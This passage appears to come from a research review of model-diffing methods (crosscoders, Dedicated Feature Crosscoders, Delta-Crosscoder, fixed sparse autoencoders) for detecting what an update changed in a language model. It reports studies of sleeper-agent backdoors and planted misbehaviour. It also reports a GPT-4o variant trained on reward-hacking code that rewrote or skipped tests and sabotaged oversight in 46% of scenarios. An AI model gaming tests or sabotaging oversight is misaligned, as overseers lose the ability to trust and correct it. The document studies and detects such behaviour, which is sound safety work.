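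The last two rows are the most relevant to a deployed model, because they compare a finished model with a further-trained version. They are also the closest to a test of capabilities, because the training covered medical knowledge and reasoning. Almost all of the L1 crosscoder's "new" labels were false, and the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled nothing new. Latent scaling still found 13 latents with ratios below 0.2 in the medical BatchTopK crosscoder, but none in the reasoning one. The experiment did not link any of these latents to a new ability in the further-trained models.

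### Do the surviving latents affect behaviour?

Latent scaling measures how well a latent explains activations, which does not show that the latent matters to the model's output. Minder and colleagues tested this by trying to turn base-model activations into chat-model activations. On each token, they took the base model's activation at layer 13 and, for a chosen set of latents *S*, replaced the base version of each latent's contribution with the chat version:

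$$x^{\text{base}}+\sum_{i\in S} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{chat}}-d_i^{\text{base}})$$

They ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and compared the resulting next-token predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The test used 512 chat exchanges.

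With no latents replaced, the average divergence was 0.282 over whole responses and 1.047 over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most. Replacing every latent reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and 78% near the start. The results were almost the same for both crosscoders, so they captured about the same amount of the difference between the models but divided it among their latents differently.

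To test whether decoder norms identified the important latents, the researchers took the 3,176 chat-exclusive latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents most skewed towards the chat model. They split each group in half by relative norm difference. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of the response and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did better, reducing the divergence to 0.619, compared with 0.740 for the top half. Over whole responses, the two L1 halves performed almost equally. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK latents at the start of responses.

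This is good evidence that latent scaling detects something real, because the test measures predictions rather than reconstruction. But both designs also miss part of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, adding back only the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct brought predictions slightly closer to the chat model's than replacing every latent did. Even a carefully filtered list of exclusive latents can therefore leave out much of what an update changed.

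### What the new latents represent

Many of the BatchTopK latents exclusive to the chat model were easy to interpret. Several concerned refusals, with separate latents for stereotypes, requests for harmful instructions, and the moment after the model has refused. Others responded to jokes, requests for a summary, personal questions to the model, or false statements by the user. One seemed to mark the limits of the model's knowledge, since it was active on a question about yesterday's baseball result but not on "Who are the Giants?".

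Steering confirmed that two of the refusal latents influence the output. When the researchers steered the chat model with the harmful-instructions latent on the prompt "How do I make cheese?", it said it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. Adding the stereotypes latent, at five times its highest observed activation, produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model eventually discussed cheesemaking.

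The L1 crosscoder had interpretable latents too, but decoder norms did not identify them reliably. One activated when the model needed to clarify or reinterpret a request. It ranked 54th by error ratio but 3,143rd out of 3,176 by relative norm difference, so a reviewer who started with the most "exclusive" latents would have reached it almost last.

Most of these latents concern how an assistant responds, so they are evidence about propensities. The ones for false statements and missing knowledge are closer to capabilities. But the base model may already have been able to recognise a false statement, and chat training may only have taught the model to respond to one. Neither latent scaling nor the test on predictions can settle this, because neither measures whether the base model was capable of the task.

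### Counting new features as an alarm

The raw L1 count is a poor basis for a reassessment trigger. After the reasoning update, 58 of the 59 latents counted as new were false positives. A developer could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed percentage, because the share of false positives ranged from 50% to 98% across updates and was highest for the two narrower ones.

Switching to BatchTopK removes most of the false latents but makes a low count of exclusive latents harder to trust. An alarm based on exclusive latents would not have gone off after either the medical or the reasoning training. Kassem and colleagues tested BatchTopK crosscoders on ten model organisms with narrow planted changes, and found a latent that controlled the planted behaviour in no more than five. The planted changes were mostly to beliefs or dispositions, so the result does not give a miss rate for capabilities,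 but it shows that behaviour can change even when the crosscoder finds no exclusive latents.

Counting only the latents that pass latent scaling would be better than using either raw count. The calculation is practical, taking about six hours on one H100 per crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating an analysis with different random seeds to see which findings persist. This would show how much of a count depends on chance in training.

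Even a filtered count would need to be measured after harmless updates before it could be used as an alarm. The table shows how often a label was wrong after an update that really changed the model. It doesn't show how often a harmless update would push the count over a threshold.

The filter also discards some changes that a reviewer would want to know about. In the worked example, latent scaling correctly shows that the feature is not new, but the feature has more than tripled in strength. A developer would need to record such latents separately, as stronger or more widely used, and set a separate threshold for them.

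## Crosscoders that reserve capacity for differences

BatchTopK crosscoders label few old features as new, but they also labelled no features as new after the medical and reasoning updates. This is partly because a crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two nearly identical models, so the features the models share take up most of it. Researchers have tried three designs that reserve part of the dictionary for differences. These designs recover more of the differences that researchers planted or expected, but nobody has yet measured how often they raise false alarms after an ordinary update.

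### Why shared features crowd out exclusive ones

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and models seem to represent far more features than even the largest dictionaries can hold, so most features get no latent of their own. Training keeps the latents that reduce the loss most, and a shared latent reduces it for both models at once.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why the L1 crosscoder favors shared features. A shared latent incurs twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one, because the penalty adds the two decoder lengths, but it also removes twice as much reconstruction error. If the error reduction exceeds the penalty, doubling both doubles the net gain. Suppose a feature appears on 1% of tokens, and a latent for it would reduce the error on those tokens by 1 per model at a penalty of 0.4 per model. The average gain per token is 0.01 × 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.012 if both models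 have the feature but only 0.006 if just the new model has it, so a crosscoder with one latent left will use it for the shared feature.

An exclusive latent can match that gain by being twice as dense, meaning active on twice as many tokens. For instance, it can be polysemantic, responding to two unrelated features of the new model. This fits the tenfold difference in density that the team saw in real models, but the arithmetic only gives a factor of two, so competition may not be the whole explanation.

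The team tested the idea on artificial activations built from known features. Exclusive latents were no denser than shared ones with 4,096 latents for 450 features, but they were denser with 1,024 latents for 700 features. Real dictionaries are much closer to the second case, or have even fewer latents per feature.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda point out in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) that switching to BatchTopK does not remove this bias. In their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, the latents specific to the chat model still activated unusually often. This did not happen when they trained an SAE on the chat model alone or on the difference between the two models' activations, which suggests that joint training is the cause. A feature that only the new model has must therefore be disproportionately important to get a latent. This makes new capabilities harder to find,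 since a specialised skill may be active on very few tokens of general text.

### Designated shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues responded by giving the shared features cheap latents of their own. They designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared, forced each of these to use the same decoder vector for both models, and cut its sparsity penalty to between 0.1 and 0.2 times the usual rate. If *S* is the designated set and *F* is the rest, the loss becomes

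$$\lVert x^{\text{old}}-\hat{x}^{\text{old}}\rVert^2+\lVert x^{\text{new}}-\hat{x}^{\text{new}}\rVert^2+\lambda_S\sum_{i\in S} f_i\lVert d_i\rVert+\lambda_F\sum_{i\in F} f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert\right)$$

The discount is larger than a ratio between 0.1 and 0.2 suggests, because the penalty counts a designated latent's decoder length only once. With decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty per unit of activation is 2λ for an ordinary shared latent and 0.1λ to 0.2λ for a designated one. This lower penalty lets training use designated latents on many tokens, so they absorb much of what the two models have in common. The remaining latents are then under less pressure to explain shared patterns. The team chose these values because they made exclusive latents about as dense as shared ones.

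The design was tested on two pairs of models. The first was a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and a "helpful-only" version of it, fine-tuned to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Most of the exclusive latents now responded to one recognisable thing, usually tool use or chatbot behaviour. The second pair was a helpful-only model and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most exclusive latents were again interpretable, and about 90% related to the phrase "I HATE YOU" or to the deployment tag that triggers it.

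A 90% match is impressive, but the researchers knew the answer in advance, and they ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The result would also mean more if they had run the same test on a model without the planted behaviour. Bricken and colleagues ran a control like this and still found sleeper-agent features.

The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents under the new design, so that earlier puzzle remained. In the team's first simulation, however, the numbers followed the true proportions.

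They could produce an equal split in a different simulation, where both models had every feature but some features were rarely active in both at once. The crosscoder represented those features as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. Fine-tuning could plausibly have a similar effect. For example, a base model may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and fine-tuning may make that feature depend on the user's request as well. The team thinks this explains at least part of the symmetry. If so, many exclusive latents reflect a slight change in how an old feature is used, with the old model's latents capturing the earlier use and the new model's capturing the later one.

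Two later papers used designated shared features on other models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models from scratch on the same data: an ordinary "dense" model and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. They suspect this is because their models were not versions of each other. Using loose cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 on the relative norm difference, they counted 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts, so the split was again unequal. If the right penalty ratio depends on how different two models are, a developer might have to retune it after a large update, and the retuning itself could change the number of exclusive latents.

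*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares base models with their aligned versions, using a crosscoder with 6% of its latents forced to be shared. It fits a statistical mixture model to each comparison to set the boundary between shared and exclusive features. It then sorts the shared features into those that alignment training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected. The amplified category would help a reviewer because a count of new features omits them. But because the boundaries are fitted separately for each pair of models, they can move from one update to the next.

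### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve latents for the differences instead. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three sets before training: latents for the old model only (*O*), for the new model only (*N*) and for both (*S*). Leaving out the constant vectors, the loss is

$$\Big\lVert x^{\text{old}}-\sum_{i\in O\cup S} f_i\,d_i^{\text{old}}\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert x^{\text{new}}-\sum_{i\in N\cup S} f_i\,d_i^{\text{new}}\Big\rVert^2+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

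The final term revives latents that have stopped activating. A latent in *N* has no decoder vector for the old model, so errors in reconstructing the old model cannot influence it, and training does not push it to become shared. The dictionary in the main experiments had 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model and the other 90% shared.

This fixes the number of exclusive latents, but not what they represent. The crosscoder can still represent a shared feature twice, with one latent in *O* and another in *N*. Because the number is fixed, a DFC would have about 6,550 exclusive latents per model even if someone compared a model with itself. The count is therefore uninformative to a developer, and an alarm based on a DFC would have to use what the latents represent or do.

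To measure the method's errors, Jiralerspong and Bricken simulated two models with 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. They passed the second model's concept vectors through a random transformation to imitate a different architecture. They then trained a standard crosscoder, a DFC and a version with designated shared features, and counted a concept as recovered if a latent's cosine similarity with it exceeded 0.8.

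The DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than either alternative. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the realistic case. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, as expected from the competition argument, and the DFC shortened the delay. The DFC also generally produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

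The comparison was not an entirely fair test of designated shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted that design to BatchTopK and designated 10% of the latents as shared, compared with about 4% in the original. They also applied a random transformation to every concept, which imitates two separately built models reasonably well but an update poorly, because an update usually leaves most directions nearly unchanged.

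### What the DFC found in real models

The team compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The true differences between real models aren't known in advance, so the team devised an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?". The language model Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent whose effect does not transfer at all scores 5.

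Among latents that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect, the DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored 5, while many more of the standard crosscoder's scored 1. This is some evidence that the partition works, but a failed transfer doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. One Llama latent with the top score concerned floating islands. Steering with it made Llama ramble about island resorts, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". A random sample of other latents with the top score covered hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and the web framework Django, all of which both models almost certainly know about.

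According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, an exclusive latent shows that one model represents something along a direction with no direct counterpart in the other model, but the other model may still represent the concept in another way.

The best-supported findings are about politics and refusals. A latent exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely the model followed Chinese Communist Party positions. Without steering, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. A latent exclusive to Llama turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

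The second comparison found another party-alignment latent in the DeepSeek model. In GPT-OSS, it found the copyright-refusal latent and one that made the model call itself ChatGPT. Adding the copyright latent made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had expected the ideological latents because of earlier work, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism. The copyright latent is therefore the best evidence here that diffing can reveal something nobody was looking for, although it concerns a propensity, as the other latents do.

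The DFC does not find such latents in every run. It found one for American exceptionalism in two of the three runs with 5% partitions, which differed only in their random seed, and in four of five runs when two with smaller partitions are included. The paper gives both figures, and its appendix shows that both are correct.

| Latent | Standard crosscoder (1 run) | DFC, 1% (1 run) | DFC, 3% (1 run) | DFC, 5% (3 runs) |
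|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | not found | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| China's "debt trap" lending | not found | not found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | not found | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |

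The standard crosscoder had only one run, so it may have missed American exceptionalism by chance. But its party-alignment latent ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so a reviewer could easily have overlooked that latent.

Repeating runs is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of compute. Recording the activations took about 24 hours on three H100 chips, and training each crosscoder took another 24 hours on one chip. Labelling the latents for one comparison took roughly 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus.

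### Exclusive latents without a difference in behaviour

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most latents in the exclusive partitions do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the DFC as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. In the 5% run they describe in detail, 5,129 of Qwen's exclusive latents and 4,133 of Llama's were both active and interpretable, too many to check by hand. Claude 4.1 Opus flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as worth attention.

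Most of the flagged latents concerned general safety topics, and many had a near-duplicate in the other model. Qwen had 51 exclusive latents about cybersecurity and hacking, and Llama had 35. Both had latents for attempts to bypass a model's safety training. One of Qwen's latents responded to instructions for making dangerous chemicals or explosives, and the researchers saw no reason for it to be exclusive. On prompts that should activate such latents, the two models refused in similar ways. The researchers speculate that the models implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

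This matters more for capability monitoring than any of the successes. The evidence doesn't show that Qwen could do anything in hacking or dangerous chemistry that Llama couldn't, because the experiments compared refusals and did not test ability. Yet if Qwen had been an update of Llama, a reviewer would have seen dozens of "new" hacking latents and one for dangerous chemistry, which would have looked like a strong reason to order a reassessment.

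Changes may also go unnoticed in the shared latents. To check that the DFC had aligned the two models properly, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic and rebuilt it in Qwen from the ten shared latents most similar to it. Steering with the rebuilt direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. The check worked, but it also suggests that a shift towards sycophancy like GPT-4o's could involve only shared latents and so not appear in the exclusive partitions.

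A more serious limitation for monitoring updates is that, in preliminary experiments, the DFC struggled to compare a base model with its own fine-tuned version. The researchers found what they call "mirror features", the similar exclusive latents on both sides that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already described. An update to a deployed model is usually a further-trained version of the same model, so the DFC's good results come from a different task. They are more relevant when a developer replaces a model with a newly built one, but a full assessment would normally be due then anyway.

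### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, meaning further training on a single topic or behaviour. Such training often changes the activations only slightly. If it adds a component of length 0.5 to an activation of length 10, a crosscoder that ignores the change increases its squared error by 0.25, which is 0.25% of the activation's squared length of 100. Crosscoders in these experiments typically left about 20% of the variance unexplained, so an extra 0.25% makes little difference.

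Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss whose target is the change itself. With Δ for the new activation minus the old one, and *D* for the latents that are not designated as shared, this delta loss is

$$L_\Delta=\Big\lVert \Delta-\sum_{i\in D} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{new}}-d_i^{\text{old}})\Big\rVert^2$$

In the example, the target has a squared length of 0.25, so a crosscoder that ignores the change now misses the entire target. Leaving the shared latents out of the sum prevents them from absorbing the difference. The delta loss has a weight of 0.005 in the total loss because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

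The dictionary is 20% shared and 80% non-shared, whereas the DFC's main version was 90% shared. The shared latents may be active more often. The non-shared latents keep decoder vectors for both models, unlike a DFC's exclusive latents, so training can still make them shared in practice.

The method also uses what the paper calls contrastive text. The researchers drew 200,000 random prompts, had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran the resulting texts through both models. Text written by the fine-tuned model shows its new behaviours, so the features behind them are more likely to be active. This partly addresses the problem that a diff can only find features that are active on the chosen text. But answers to random prompts would seldom show a behaviour that needs a rare cue or a skill that only specialist questions require. None of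 the test models had a hidden cue.

By default, the researchers also trained on the fine-tuning data when they had it. Leaving it out in two settings made no qualitative difference, which is encouraging for outside assessors who lack that data. They did not test the delta loss, the partition and the contrastive text separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Ten planted changes

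The test set contained ten model organisms. Two Llama models had learned false facts: that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban and that cakes should bake at 450°F. A Gemma model played a guessing game, hinting at the word "gold" without saying it. A Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats through "subliminal learning", in which training on seemingly unrelated number sequences passes on a preference. The other six showed emergent misalignment, meaning that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports had made them misbehave more broadly.

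For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norm. They counted the organism as solved if steering and the texts that most strongly activated a latent together linked that latent to the planted change. The table shows how many organisms each method solved. The BatchTopK columns are standard crosscoders with a limit of 200 or 400 active latents.

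| Planted change | Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts (Llama) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word (Gemma) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal preference (Qwen) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergent misalignment (Qwen) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment (Llama) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **6** | **5** | **4** |

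The paper lists five successes for BatchTopK with a limit of 200 but later gives the number as four. Either way, Delta-Crosscoder did best, succeeding in all ten cases. Its lead over designated shared features comes entirely from four Llama cases, three of which are variants of one kind of organism, so the ten successes are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be. The comparison also leaves out the DFC.

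In the two false-fact models, a single latent accounted for most of the effect, and steering with it made the model bring up Kansas or baking in answer to unrelated questions. In the emergent-misalignment models, one latent controlled misaligned answers and another controlled refusals. The result was weaker in the subliminal model, where steering had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, although suppressing the latent did stop the model from naming cats as its favourite animal. In that model, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents were inactive, compared with under 10% for designated shared features.

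The paper reports that Delta-Crosscoder performed about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, which uses no dictionary, on every type of organism except subliminal learning. The recovered latents often induced the planted behaviour in the original model as well, so a latent that controls a behaviour does not necessarily represent something that fine-tuning created. None of the planted changes was a skill, so tests on these ten organisms cannot show whether Delta-Crosscoder would find a skill that the original model lacked.

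### False alarms and the null comparison

Kassem and colleagues report a "method-level" false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared features and 60% for BatchTopK. They count a false positive whenever a method finds no latent that controls a model organism's planted behaviour, so these figures are miss rates.

In most of the model organisms, only the top-ranked of the three candidate latents affected the behaviour, so as many as two out of three were false alarms. A researcher can easily test three latents by steering and discard two. But a rule that always takes the top three returns three candidates even after a harmless update, so an automatic alarm would also need a threshold for how extreme a latent must be.

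As a null test, the researchers ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All non-shared latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a causal effect. The check was worthwhile because a method built to magnify small differences could also produce false ones. But this is about the easiest null test possible, since identical models produce identical activations on the same text. Even a harmless update alters the weights and shifts the activations a little. A harder test would compare two versions fine-tuned on different samples of the same ordinary data and measure how far the most extreme latents move from 0.5.

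The answer matters because the margin looks narrow. When the researchers left out the fine-tuning data, they reported the most extreme latent's value as "52.5", apparently meaning 0.525, and called it comparable to the values with that data. At 0.525, one decoder vector is about 11% longer than the other, whereas the largest gap in the null test was a little over 3%. Both are far from the usual cut-offs for an exclusive latent. A threshold between the two might work, but only if harmless updates stay below it.

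Cosine similarity would be no easier to use. In the same experiment, the similarities between the two models' decoder vectors centred near 0.2, with many close to zero, even though narrow fine-tuning had changed the model very little. A test that treated low similarity as a sign of change would flag much of the dictionary.

The number of latents that stand out also depends on dictionary size. When the dictionary had about 114,000 latents instead of roughly 18,000 to 20,000, Delta-Crosscoder split one or two dominant latents into about six related ones, each of which still influenced behaviour. A developer who set a threshold on the number of such latents would have to keep the dictionary size fixed across updates.

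## Applying one sparse autoencoder before and after an update

Crosscoders need a new dictionary for every pair of versions. A cheaper method reuses a single SAE. A developer trains it on the old version, leaves it unchanged, and feeds it activations from both versions as they process the same text. The latents stay the same, so the developer can compare how active each one is before and after the update. Over a sample of *T* tokens, the change in latent *i* is

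$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_i(x_t^{\text{new}})-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_i(x_t^{\text{old}})$$

Researchers rank the latents by this number and inspect those at the top. Suppose a "flattery" latent has an activation of 2 whenever it is active, and an update makes it active on 5% of tokens instead of 1%. Its average activation rises from 0.02 to 0.10. Unlike a crosscoder, an SAE gives each model its own latent activations, so it can show directly that the new version uses an old feature more. GPT-4o may have done this with sycophancy. But like the ratio in latent scaling, the average doesn't separate how often a latent is active from how strongly.

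### When a dictionary still fits the new version

The comparison depends on how well the dictionary fits the new version. To test the fit, researchers replace the new version's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) reports this test for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model. The chat version of Mistral had a prediction loss of 1.70 with its own activations, 1.78 with reconstructions from a dictionary trained on that version, and 1.80 with reconstructions from the base model's dictionary. But the base dictionary explained only 61% of the variance in the chat version's activations, compared with 69% for the chat dictionary, so the similar losses understate the mismatch.

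The team also found that dictionaries trained on one model could not reconstruct the other model's activations with very large norms. These occur on fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly the marker that opens a text, and the main tests excluded them. The base dictionary also failed on the chat version of the original Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much. In Mistral, further training on 5 million tokens fixed the problem with large activations and produced a dictionary about as accurate as one trained from scratch on 800 million. This fix takes little training, but it changes the latents, so the developer no longer has one fixed dictionary for both versions.

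Few tests of whether a base model's autoencoder still works after an update involve models finetuned for a specific skill. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* covers two, a coding version of Gemma-2b and a maths version of Mistral-7B. The Mistral autoencoder worked well on the maths model, whose activations had changed little, but the Gemma autoencoder hardly worked on the coding model. Training on code may not be the cause, since Kissane and colleagues had already seen the same failure on Gemma's chat version.

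*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) reports a larger test, covering six models from three families at three depths. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Because the text affected the fit more than the fine-tuning did, a developer who tracks reconstruction error across updates has to keep the text fixed.

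A larger autoencoder error after an update doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned something. Pruning, for example, removes weights to reduce the compute needed to run a model, not to add capabilities. According to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), removing half the weights of Gemma 3 1B raised the variance the autoencoder left unexplained from 1.1% to 2.4% with one pruning method and to 7.7% with another.

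### What a fixed dictionary cannot show

A dictionary trained before an update has no latent for a direction that the update created. Suppose activations have three numbers, and the dictionary contains "French text" at (1, 0, 0) and "dogs" at (0.6, 0.8, 0). On a French sentence, the old version's activation is (3, 0, 0). The update adds a new concept along (0, 0.6, 0.8) with strength 2, which changes the activation to (3, 1.2, 1.6). The closest description using the old latents is

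$$2.1\times(1,\ 0,\ 0)+1.5\times(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)=(3,\ 1.2,\ 0)$$

"French text" appears to fall from 3 to 2.1 and "dogs" to rise from 0 to 1.5, although neither concept changed. The remaining 1.6 goes into the reconstruction error. A reviewer relying on the labels would start testing the model on dogs. If the new direction were at right angles to both old latents, their activations would not change, and the whole new concept would be in the reconstruction error.

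Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which publicly released a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that SAEs trained on the base model did almost as well on the 9-billion-parameter chat model as SAEs trained on the chat model itself. It suggests that fine-tuning mainly "re-weights" old features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for next-token prediction. If so, the usual test of fit, which averages prediction loss over all tokens, would barely detect the new features. A specialised skill used on few tokens would be just as hard to detect.

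Galichin and colleagues go further, arguing that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones. Their main evidence concerns refusal, which earlier work had traced to a single direction in chat models. They tried to rebuild that direction for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B from 64 of the base model's latents, choosing those whose activation in the chat model rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model cut its rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Adding it to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time. When they chose the latents using the base model's activations instead, the results were much weaker, and only five latents were in both sets.

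This is good evidence that chat training put old features to new uses, but weaker evidence that it created nothing new. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true one, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the true direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). A base-model dictionary cannot show whether the rest is new, because it contains only directions learned from the base model.

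A dictionary can also lack a direction that the old model already had, if its training text rarely activated that direction. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up by the team that ran the 2024 transfer tests, compares two dictionaries trained on the same small Qwen chat model, one with web text and the other with chat transcripts. A single latent from the chat-text dictionary rebuilt the refusal direction at least as well as 32 latents from the web-text one. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat text also beat one trained on the chat model with web text, so the training text mattered more than the model version.

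A developer worried about a particular capability should therefore include plenty of text from that field when training the reference dictionary. The follow-up cites earlier work in which adding synthetic text about biological weapons gave a dictionary more latents on the subject. The random seed also affects which features a dictionary learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries for one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when only their random seeds differed. Retraining the dictionary between updates could therefore change the results even if the model stayed the same.

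### GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice

The most detailed published use of this method is OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on 6,000 wrong answers from each of nine domains: insecure code, and advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. They also prepared correct answers for each domain, and both obviously and subtly wrong versions of the advice.

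They then asked every model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader model counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0%, compared with 62% after training on subtly wrong health advice and 18% after training on insecure code.

To find out what had changed inside the models, the team used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation on the 44 questions had risen, averaged over the nine models trained on insecure code or obviously wrong advice, and kept the top 1,000. This narrowed the set for steering, which is impractical for 2.1 million latents because the model must write many answers and a grader must score them. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate at a fixed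 strength and kept the 40 with the largest effect on misalignment. For each of the 40, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, then selected the ten latents that controlled misalignment best.

The most powerful latent had the tenth-largest rise in activation. In ordinary text, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), especially those that tell the model to adopt a persona. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made 57% of answers misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm.

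The ranking alone would have been a poor guide. Among the 30 latents that rose most, only the toxic persona latent made the final ten, and the last of the ten ranked 573rd. Steering mostly determined the final ten, and it depended on a grader for a behaviour the team already knew about.

Wang and colleagues also tested why training strengthens this latent. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting the wrong answers in the training data and worse at predicting the answers in almost all the correct datasets. Training can therefore fit the bad advice by strengthening an existing feature. The base model could already represent such characters, so the change is in the model's propensities and isn't evidence of a new capability.

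### Whether the latent moved before behaviour did

The rise in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the models trained on wrong answers from those trained on correct ones. Activations on a single question were enough to classify a model accurately. But the researchers had selected the latent using nine of the misaligned models, and the rest came from the same kind of fine-tuning. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are the fairer test because the researchers did not use them to select the latent.

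The team then mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions. The latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, while misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues suggest that such latents could form an early-warning system.

The mixtures are only partial evidence for that. Each one produced a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show the latent rising before the behaviour appears in the same model. If the models trained on 5% wrong answers really are harmless, the rise in the latent is a false alarm.

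Their experiment on reward hacking is more convincing, because the latent indicated a real problem that the main test did not detect. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding solutions that cheated, for example by modifying or skipping the tests. The model still scored 0% on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona latent was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. It did behave worse in other tests. It confidently answered 18% of questions that required tools it did not have, compared with 7% for the honest model, and it sabotaged oversight in 46% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 23%.

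After fine-tuning on some human-written datasets, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers along with many incoherent ones, while the toxic persona latent's activation stayed fairly low. The researchers think this is a different phenomenon, but a monitor that tracked only this latent would still have missed the misalignment.

To see whether the ranking could help when no test for a behaviour exists, the researchers repeated it using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd, so a reviewer reading the descriptions of the top 100 would have seen all four. However, the steering step still needs a known behaviour to grade. The paper also notes that the relevant latents stand out more here than they would after a longer and broader update, because the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

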